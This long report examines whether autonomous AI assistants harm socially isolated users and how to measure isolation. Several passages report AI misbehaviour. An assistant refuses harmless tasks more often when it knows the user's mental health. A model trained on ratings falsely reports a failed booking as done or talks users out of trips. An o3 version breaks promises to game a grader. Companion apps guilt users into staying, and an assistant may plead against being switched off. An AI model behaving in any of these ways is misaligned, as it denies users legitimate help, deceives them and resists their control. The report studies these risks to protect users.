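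The booking setting is closer to an autonomous assistant's work. The model tried to book a ticket with a software tool, but the tool returned an error. Users could not see the tool calls and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

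Isolation delays the discovery of an assistant's lie. If the assistant falsely reports that it has booked a heating repair, the 78-year-old may wait in the cold for days because no neighbor drops in to ask when the engineer is coming. This weakness is not due to gullibility, since almost no one watches an assistant's tool calls.

#### Failed tests and partial remedies

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Many of the trained models scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the difference vanished. A general test contains few of the clues that trigger the behavior, so a good score is weak evidence that an assistant is safe for an unusual user.

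The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behavior only a little but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

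Reading the model's reasoning might not help a relative much either. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

#### Whether isolation could become the trigger

The experiment has serious limits as evidence about isolated people. The model was small, although similar harm appeared in larger Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The users were simulated, and the conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Most importantly, the vulnerable users were designed to be gullible and overdependent, not isolated.

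Training on user ratings would make isolation a trigger for harmful behavior only if isolation predicted those ratings. If a lonely man gave a thumbs up to anything friendly, the model might learn to flatter people with similar inboxes, but it would not learn this from a recluse who distrusted flattery. Some research has found lonely people easier to persuade, which makes the first case plausible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, names lonely people with poor social networks as those at highest risk of manipulation, but it does not measure that risk. The effect also depends on how the developer collects ratings. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so it cannot learn to target their individual weaknesses.

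Real ratings contain some of the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand could have severely distorted the user's beliefs. The risk was higher when users seemed vulnerable. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Training directly on such ratings would therefore reward some of the behavior that creates these risks. The study does not show that Claude singled out vulnerable people, because they may ask for different things than other users do.

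### Later evidence on models that behave differently

A model may also behave well only because it expects something to score it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader, the program that scores a model's answers in training, rewarded finishing the task, and the other that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

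A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned the opposite. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training thus made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave unpredictably when no grader is present. An assistant that can read an isolated user's inbox might infer that nobody checks its work and stop being careful. This is speculation, because the experiment changed the model's beliefs about what the grader wanted, not about whether anyone was watching, and it involved no isolated users.

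Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the description of the user directly. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, they ran 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. The chatbots behaved worse with these users than with healthy ones who had the same aims, and their behavior worsened as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better, except for Grok. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and what they wrote differed with their condition, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of knowing who the user is.

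*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B encouraged a distressed user to withdraw further from other people. This is worrying for companion chatbots, but a single conversation cannot show that assistants treat isolated users worse than other users.

The best comparison so far is *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim gave agents the same 176 tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, or with that biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The extra information usually made the agents more cautious on harmful tasks. DeepSeek 3.2's average score for carrying out these tasks fell from 38.9% with no biography to 32.1% with one, and to 29.2% with the added sentence. Adding the sentence to the biography had a small effect that was often not statistically reliable.

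The caution extended to harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when it knew nothing about the user, and 46.0% when it had read the biography and the sentence. If models reacted to isolation in the same way, they might refuse legitimate help to people who have nobody else to ask. But Yildirim measured whether agents would carry out malicious requests, and an assistant can harm its user without receiving one.

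### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure whether assistants harm isolated users more. The closest ones vary the user's wealth, mental health or general vulnerability. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied age, gender and nationality in requests for advice, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) changed only the user's name and scored what agents did. The *AgentFairBench* design could be adapted fairly easily to test isolation.

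Such an experiment would give an assistant identical tasks in a simulated home and vary only the user's social contacts. The 78-year-old's inbox would contain weekly messages from her daughter and lunch invitations from a neighbor in one version, and newsletters of the same length in the other. Her age, health, savings and instructions would stay the same. The contacts should appear only in the inbox and calendar, because stating that she has no friends might reveal to the assistant that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

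The tasks should cover all four sources of harm. The assistant could pay ordinary bills, choose between a cheap product and a sponsored one, deal with a false invoice, answer a nephew who asks for a money transfer, and report on a booking that failed where the user couldn't see it. Researchers would measure the money lost, check whether the assistant admitted its errors, and count refusals of harmless tasks to detect the overcaution that Yildirim found.

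Two other comparisons would help explain any difference. In half the runs, the inbox would show that an accountant reviews the bank statements each week. If the assistant behaved worse only without the accountant, it would be responding to a lack of oversight rather than a lack of friends. Another version would give the user many contacts but have her say she feels lonely, which would separate isolation from loneliness.

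The experiment would need many runs because serious errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version. That is feasible in simulation, although they would have to repeat the experiment for new models. They could also repeat the training by Williams and colleagues with isolation as the clue. If isolated users gave the same ratings as everyone else, the training should not lead the model to single them out.

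### If most harm is plain error

A skeptic could argue that the focus on targeting is misplaced because most harm will come from mistakes that are equally likely for all users, and isolation will affect only how long they last. Some evidence supports this view. Yue had colleagues and expert knowledge and still lost her email. The models in the flight experiment mostly treated disadvantaged users better, and Yildirim's agents became more cautious. Targeting has appeared only where researchers designed training that rewarded it.

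How long harm lasts can matter more than everything else. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of a well-connected user's expected harm comes from plain error and 10% from sources that isolation could make more frequent. If isolation tripled the 10%, total harm would rise by a fifth (0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2). If isolation instead made harm last thirty days rather than one, losses that build up at a steady rate would be thirty times as large. To increase total harm that much through frequency alone, isolation would have to make the harms in the 10% 291 times as frequent.

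Discovering a sudden, irreversible loss sooner helps little, so any effect of isolation on such losses has to come from how often they happen or how badly they affect the user. Equal error rates for isolated users and others would not make the harm equal, since a failed heating repair is more dangerous for someone with nowhere else to spend the night.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, the skeptic's assumption that an assistant errs equally often with isolated users and others is a sensible default for most assistants. It is riskiest for an assistant trained on its users' own ratings, because that training can reward the model for treating people differently, and the model has the information to do so.

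## Whether the assistant itself makes its user more isolated

An assistant could treat isolated users like everyone else and still lengthen the time to discovery, if using it leaves them with fewer people who would notice their absence. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of chatbots. Several found that heavy users spend less time with other people, but chatbots may not be the cause, because people with little company have more reason to talk to one.

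### People with few contacts seek out chatbots

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship. They were also more willing to tell the chatbot personal things, although they did not use it more intensively overall.

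The link between having a small social network and using a chatbot for companionship is weak. The researchers' statistical model, which also included age, gender, relationship status and length of use, explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave companionship as their main reason. The link was not statistically significant when the researchers judged companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbot, or from the chat logs that 237 of them donated. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship.

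People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are also a poor guide to whether they treat it as a companion. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later studied Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* and found that people who used the chatbot more intensively at the start used it more for companionship about a year later. The 78-year-old who gets an assistant to pay her bills might also come to treat it as company.

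*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief did not build up over a week of daily use, and in another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Relief from loneliness also does not shorten the time to discovery, so a widow who feels better after an evening with a chatbot will still wait just as long for help if she falls.

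### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI reduces contact with people. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

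Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of these people, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so most of the group were not looking for a friend.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This small effect would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations and the sense of social support by 0.10. The fourteen-day group also reported more social interactions in daily questionnaires, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change measurably.

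Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Its members said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not vary with time spent on AI each day.

These results call for caution because everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (25.7%) than the fourteen-day group (14.1%), although a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the true size of an effect measured at a third of that could easily be somewhat larger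 or smaller. Still, loneliness, daily contact and social support all moved in the direction expected if AI had been displacing contact with people.

### Errands and requests for help

The participants' written answers suggest how the displacement works. In 7.7% of the answers from the fourteen-day group, people said they had turned to others for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

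When someone calls a sister for a recipe, the contact is a by-product of needing the recipe, and an assistant that provides it removes the reason for the call. ChatGPT mostly replaces questions to other people. An autonomous assistant can also take over errands, so it could displace more contact than ChatGPT did. No one appears to have measured this for assistants with broad control.

Suppose the 78-year-old goes to the pharmacy on Mondays, the supermarket on Thursdays and the bank on Saturdays, and that somebody at each would raise the alarm if she didn't appear. Her absence could then go unnoticed for three days at most. If the assistant takes over the groceries and the banking, the longest gap becomes seven days. At $400 a day, as in the earlier example of fraudulent invoices, the possible loss rises from $1,200 to $2,800. In practice, most cashiers would probably do nothing, but a regular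 customer in a small town might well be missed.

The result may not carry over directly to very isolated people. Participants who lost access to ChatGPT could ask a relative or a colleague, while someone with neither might go without an answer. Taking AI away from such a person could leave them with less help and no more company. If a housebound man has not been to a shop in years, having groceries delivered does not reduce his contact with people. An assistant could even increase it by arranging a lift to a club or reminding him to call an old friend.

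The danger is probably greatest for people who have few friends but still run their own errands. They have some contact left to lose, and each bit of it matters more to them than to people with many friends. One simple precaution is for the user to keep doing at least one regular errand without the assistant, preferably one where somebody knows them by name.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

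Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

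This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues. With groups of 78 and 77 people, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, and it would usually miss one of 0.10. Ten minutes of assigned conversation a day also replaces much less of a person's life than an assistant they have relied on for years.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. But how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on a separate scale of social health. They may have been wrong about the benefit, or the scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect it.

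*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by a team that included several OpenAI employees. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open). On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays rather than the chatbot.

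People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else could explain the link. For example, a man whose closest friend moved away during the trial might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people for that reason alone. Fang and colleagues also report that personal conversations led to less socializing among people who already socialized little. This finding is the closest to an isolated user's situation, but it was one of many comparisons and needs to be replicated.

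Studies without random assignment have the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues followed up 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after an average of twelve months. At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and users who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so either could have come first. Use at the start had no direct link with later well-being.

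In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of non-users whose earlier posts were similar, over the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. Replika users came to express more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in their posts, but also more interest in other people. Matching on earlier posts can't rule out that some users had just lost a partner and turned to Replika because of it. In interviews, 18 users of companion chatbots described emotional support and practice at socializing, but also withdrawal from others.

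| Study | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Took AI assistants away for 14 days | One day without AI | Less loneliness, more contact in person |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Gave people Replika for 21 days | Word games | No clear difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice and topic of ChatGPT over four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Heavier users lonelier and less sociable, but use was their own choice |
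| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Nothing | Lighter users | Heavier users spent less time with people |

For an autonomous assistant, the first row deserves the most weight because it comes from a randomized experiment and is the only row about people who had already built AI into their daily tasks. It supports a small average effect on contact, but the effect might be large for a few users, and an average gives little information about them.

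### Guilt at parting

An assistant that runs errands reduces its user's contact with other people as a side effect of convenience. Some products also use language that discourages the user from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was an attempt to manipulate the user into staying.

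Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies to goodbyes, on average 37.4% of the time. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

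The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. They stayed for 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and for 98 seconds when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but guilt did not.

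An extra minute with a chatbot doesn't isolate anyone, and the experiment did not measure contact with other people. Guilt may matter more after months of use. De Freitas argues that a chatbot that appears to be in distress draws on the user's wish to look after someone, and that this may take the place of caring for other people. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets could be especially vulnerable. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

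Prolonging a goodbye makes less difference to an autonomous assistant, because it keeps working after the conversation ends. The comparable moment is when the user wants to switch it off or withdraw its access to their bank account. Pleading with the user not to do so would help preserve the assistant's control as well as the company's revenue. Anyone choosing an assistant can test for this in a few minutes by telling it that they plan to cancel.

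### Criticism of relatives and claims to understand best

A chatbot can also isolate a user by taking sides against other people, or by claiming to be the only one who understands the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 answered an emotional message by presenting itself as the one person who understood the user's work. Grok-4.7 answered the same message by explaining that it does not experience things as a person would.

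The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Zane Shamblin, a recent master's graduate of Texas A&M University who died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that November. They allege that ChatGPT deepened his isolation by encouraging him to ignore his family as his depression worsened, and that it encouraged his suicide.

The complaint quotes chat logs in which Shamblin felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT told him that he didn't "owe anyone your presence just because a 'calendar' said birthday". CNN, which reviewed logs from the hours before he died, reported that ChatGPT also told him a human would take over the conversation. When he asked whether it could do that, it said it could not.

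OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to recognize distress better and guide people toward real-world support. It has since added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen.

The quoted messages are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but that they caused his withdrawal or his death remains an allegation. The family's lawyers chose the passages from a much longer record, and depression also leads people to stop answering their relatives. Even so, the birthday message is a clear example of what to look for, because a friend might have suggested he send his mother a two-line text instead.

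ChatGPT often encourages contact with other people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, an automated classifier found reminders of the value of human connection in about 23% of the text version's messages, and suggestions of social activities in about 15%. The same product can move a user toward other people or away from them, depending on the version and the conversation.

An assistant is sometimes right to criticize a user's relative. If the 78-year-old's nephew is taking money from her account, an assistant that always defended her family would help him. The assistant should tell her what the bank statement shows and suggest someone else she could talk to, such as her bank or adult protective services. Telling her to confide only in the assistant would leave her worse off, even if it were right about the nephew.

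### Confiding only in a chatbot

The people around a user may not know what is wrong. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, had loving parents, close friends and a therapist when she died by suicide in early 2025. That August, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times that Rottenberg had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry, which acted as a therapist.

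Rottenberg told Harry that she had not spoken to anyone about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to. She hid them from her human therapist. About two months before her death, she told her parents that she was suicidal but tried to reassure them. They found the conversations with Harry five months after she died.

According to Reiley, the chatbot Harry repeatedly urged her daughter to seek professional help, so it was not steering her away from other people, but no one else saw its advice. People also hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and there is no way to know whether Rottenberg would have told someone sooner without one.

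She would presumably have scored as well connected on a questionnaire about friends and visitors. Her family would have noticed within about a day if she had stopped answering the phone, but for months they did not know how serious the danger was. Time to discovery can therefore be short for one kind of problem and very long for another, even for the same person. A daughter who phones every evening may learn at once that her mother has fallen, but never that she has been asking the assistant whether life is worth living.

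### Testing for isolating behavior

Two recent projects offer ways to detect such patterns. The first examines what the AI writes and the second mainly what the user writes.

#### EUDAIMONIA

The benchmark by Huang and colleagues, first released in May 2026, consists of 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each message, and another model checks the answer against rules on behavior such as flattery, pretending to be human and prolonging the conversation. The rule most relevant to isolation forbids a model from presenting itself as a source of comfort or a replacement for human connection when a user is distressed or having relationship trouble.

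Across 26 models, answers broke that rule in 63% of the checks for it, which tied for the highest rate of any rule. An answer can break the rule just by offering comfort, which many people would consider kind. The rate would be much lower in ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected and rewrote messages to provoke violations, and applied a rule to a message only if at least one of three older models had broken it when answering that message.

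The comparison between models is more useful. Across all the rules, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 28.6%. The DeepSeek and Qwen models had rates of around 60% and showed no clear improvement over time. xAI's older Grok-3 had the highest rate, at 67.3%, so a product's record can change a lot within two years. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference.

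A model with a low total can still have a specific weakness. Grok-4.7, for example, failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the checks involving users who seemed to treat it as a person. Someone choosing an assistant for an isolated parent should therefore check a model's result on replacing human relationships rather than rely on its overall rank.

Longer conversations produced more violations. The researchers tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns, and Grok-4.7's violation rate rose to 20.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, which had ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages, fell to 11th and 14th. An autonomous assistant may talk to its user for months, so a test of at most five turns can't show how it will behave by then.

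#### The taxonomy of relational risks

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It defines 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI make personal decisions or saying that nobody else meets one's needs. It separately lists 35 kinds of harm, including loneliness, loss of autonomy and damage to other relationships.

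At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. The list is broad and includes sharing one's private life and feeling less alone, which many users would see as the purpose of a companion. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no single behavior shows a problem and advise looking for several that recur together.

They also tested whether three open-source models could find the behaviors automatically. At least one setup worked well enough for 12 of the 14. The other two were users saying they had no need to talk to others and users returning compulsively to the chatbot. The first is probably the most direct sign of isolation on the list, but no detector found any of the five instances in the data. There was only one instance of compulsive return, so both results rest on very few examples.

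Even the detectors that did well in tests may be less reliable in practice, because a fifth of the messages in each test set contained the behavior, far more than in real use. If a detector caught 90% of claims that only the AI meets the user's needs and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, about 96% of its alerts in the test would be correct. In the full data, only 16 of 12,726 user messages contained such a claim. The detector would find about 14 of them and raise about 127 false alarms, so only about one alert in ten would be correct.

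### Signs to watch for in a deployed assistant

An assistant that takes over every errand may isolate its user without writing anything that encourages isolation, so conversations reveal only part of the problem. Someone responsible for an isolated user should also check how many people that user still deals with. The signs below follow from the evidence above, but no study has tested how well they predict isolation.

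| Sign | Where to look | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user speaks to fewer different people each month | Phone bill, calendar | Illness, winter, a friend's death |
| Deliveries and online forms have replaced every regular errand | Order history, bank statement | The user can no longer get out |
| The assistant declines invitations or fails to pass on messages | Sent mail, compared with what friends say they sent | The user asked it to |
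| It criticizes relatives on the user's word alone, or advises secrecy | Conversations the user agrees to share | A relative really is abusive |
| It claims to understand the user better than other people do | The same conversations | The user asked for role-play |
| It pleads or stalls when the user ends a chat or withdraws access | A trial cancellation | It is warning of a real consequence, such as an unpaid bill |
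| The user says that they no longer need other people | Ordinary conversation | Relief at leaving a bad relationship |

The counts mean little without a baseline, so a daughter who sets up the assistant could first note how many people her mother speaks to in a normal week and which errands take her out of the house, then compare after three months. Long-term use deserves as much attention as heavy use, because the effect on loneliness in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues was larger for people with older accounts.

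Anyone checking whether a user has become more isolated should look at the phone bill and calendar before reading private chats, because reading them can itself become a means of control, particularly for a relative who already manages the money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. Two months with little contact might justify inviting the 78-year-old to lunch or handing the grocery trip back to her, but not taking the assistant away. A fall in contact is worth acting on even if the assistant did not cause it, because harm takes longer to discover when the user sees fewer people.

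## Finding out how isolated a user is

Anyone who sets up an assistant needs to know how isolated its user is, to judge the danger at the start and to notice if the isolation worsens. *Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* (2020), a report by the US National Academies, cites a review of 54 questionnaires on social relationships. There is no "gold standard" among such questionnaires, according to *Measuring Social Isolation*, a guide from the US Administration for Community Living. Three of the shortest take a few minutes each, but a user can get a reassuring score on any of them even if nobody would notice their absence for weeks.

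### Three short questionnaires

The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures social isolation most directly. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer scores 0 points for nobody, 1 for one person, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more, so the total runs from 0 to 30.

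A score below 12 on the abbreviated Lubben Social Network Scale counts as isolation. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, people who score this low can name, on average, fewer than two people for each question, so they often have no substitute if one of them is away. Lubben, Iliffe and colleagues (2006), in *Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale*, tested the scale on older people living at home in three European cities. It classified 20% of them as at risk in Hamburg, 15% in London and 11% in Solothurn, Switzerland. The answers were consistent with one another, and the scores correlated well with the other measures the researchers used as a check.

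Studies apply the cut-off differently. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* also counts a score of exactly 12 as isolation, so a woman who names two people for every question would be classed as isolated in that study but not in most others.

The three-item UCLA loneliness scale measures a feeling. People say how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others, and get 1 point for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often". Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, tested it on 2,182 people in a national telephone survey and 229 in Chicago. Its internal consistency was 0.72 in both groups (1 would be perfect), which is good for three questions. In Chicago it correlated at 0.82 with the 20-question scale its questions came from. Maher, Dragostinov and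 colleagues, in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, point out that the shared questions inflate that correlation. They also found that the short scale measures almost nothing but loneliness.

Loneliness scores are a poor guide to isolation. Hughes and colleagues compared the scores with facts such as marital status and living arrangements, and none of these explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. People close to someone can't reliably answer the questions for them either. Maher and colleagues had 352 people, in pairs of partners, friends or relatives, answer for themselves and for each other, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.47.

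The Friendship Scale mixes isolation and loneliness. Its six statements about the past four weeks cover, for example, how easily the person could contact others and whether they felt separate from people even in company. *Psychometric properties of the World Health Organization WHOQOL-AGE Scale in Singapore* reports an internal consistency of 0.83 for the scale. Totals run from 0 to 24, and low totals indicate isolation. However, *The impact of social isolation and loneliness on the well-being of carers* treats three of the statements as measuring isolation and three as measuring loneliness, so a low total can come from either.

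Gimm and Beach (2020), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, gave the Friendship Scale to 528 people aged 60 or older and classified 12.5% as isolated. The isolated group found invented scam offers more believable, scoring an average of 2.44 out of 12, compared with 1.44 for the rest. These results are preliminary and concern only credulity, as they did not measure actual losses.

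### What the questionnaires leave out

None of the three includes a question about who would notice if the user stopped communicating, and how many days that would take, though this is the question that matters most for an assistant's safety.

The Lubben score can be badly wrong, in both directions, as a guide to how soon someone would notice a problem. Suppose the 78-year-old has no friends and one relative, a daughter who phones every evening. She gets one point for each question about relatives and none for friends, a total of 3, which is far below the cut-off. Yet her daughter would notice a problem within a day. Now suppose a retired teacher has lunch once a month with four cousins and four old friends, and would trust any of them with a secret or ask them for help. He scores 18. If he has a stroke the evening after the lunch, it could be a month before anyone notices.

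The other two questionnaires are no better for this purpose. The loneliness scale has no questions about who is in touch with the user. The Friendship Scale has one about whether the user can easily reach others, but discovery depends on others trying to reach the user.

The National Academies rightly criticize older questionnaires for ignoring texts and video calls when measuring isolation. But counting texts could make an assistant's user look safer than they are, because texts are the easiest kind of contact for an assistant to answer in the user's place.

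### An interview about who would notice

A better approach is to ask the user directly in a conversation of about ten minutes. Nobody has validated the questions proposed below.

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| If you stopped answering today, who would notice first, and after how many days? | The answer is an estimate of the time to discovery |
| When were you last out of touch for a day or more, and who got in contact? | A real event is a check on the estimate |
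| Who has a key or a door code, and how soon could they come? | A person who notices may be unable to get in |
| Who else can see your bank account, and how often do they look? | A user whom a swindler has fooled is still answering the phone |
| Do any of these people reach you through the assistant? | It might reply for you, and they would think you were well |
| Who knows that you have an assistant and how to turn it off? | Someone may find the problem but be unable to stop it |

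Suppose the 78-year-old says that her daughter gets in touch every Sunday, and that a neighbor with a key would notice on a Thursday if her trash can wasn't out. The longest she could go unnoticed is four days, from Sunday to Thursday. But if the daughter gets in touch by text and the assistant usually writes the reply, the daughter might not notice that something is wrong. Without her check, the longest gap is seven days. Nobody but the user sees the bank account, so a theft could continue indefinitely. It therefore makes sense to record separate estimates of how long silence and missing money could go unnoticed.

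With the user's permission, the interviewer should also call the people the user names. The neighbor might say that if she stopped seeing the 78-year-old, she would assume the user had gone to stay with her daughter. Someone who controls the user's money should not do the interview, or at least not alone. If a nephew with the bank password asks who else sees the statements, he learns from an honest answer whether anyone would catch him stealing.

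Both ACL and the National Academies advise against inventing unvalidated tools. That advice makes sense for organizations that want to compare their clients or measure whether a program has reduced isolation, and they should use the Lubben scale alongside the interview. The interview is only meant to collect facts about one household, which a phone call can often confirm. People may still be too optimistic about how soon someone would miss them. One way to check is to record their estimates and compare them with how long it takes someone to notice the next time they go into the hospital unexpectedly.

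### How often a screen would be wrong

An organization with many clients may want to screen them first and interview only those who seem isolated. If 12.5% of users are isolated, the share that Gimm and Beach found, then a group of 1,000 includes 125 isolated users and 875 others. A screen that is right 80% of the time for both groups would flag 100 of the isolated users and miss 25. It would also wrongly flag 175 of the others, so only 36% of the 275 flagged users would be isolated.

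The result depends heavily on how common isolation is. The table adds the National Academies' figure of 24% for older Americans and an invented figure of 2% for the smaller group of people whose absence nobody would notice for days.

| Share of users with the condition | Flagged, of 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 344 | 192 (56%) | 48 |
| 12.5% | 275 | 100 (36%) | 25 |
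| 2% | 212 | 16 (8%) | 4 |

A flag that is usually wrong does little harm if it leads to a ten-minute interview, but it would be a bad reason to refuse someone an assistant. The 80% figure is also only an assumption. Measuring a screen's real accuracy requires knowing for certain who is isolated, and there is no gold standard for that.

Screening may not save time. Interviewing all 1,000 users would take about 167 hours, compared with about 46 for the 275, but the stroke caregivers needed five to ten minutes each to complete the Lubben scale. If staff have to read the questions aloud, they might as well interview everyone and avoid missing the 25. A family with one elderly parent has no reason to screen first.

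### Asking the user or reading the messages

An assistant with broad control could estimate a user's isolation without asking, by counting how many different people write to the user, how often they write, and how many visits are in the calendar. This might identify isolated people who would not answer a questionnaire truthfully. Experts interviewed for *A life less lonely* believed that people under-report loneliness on questionnaires.

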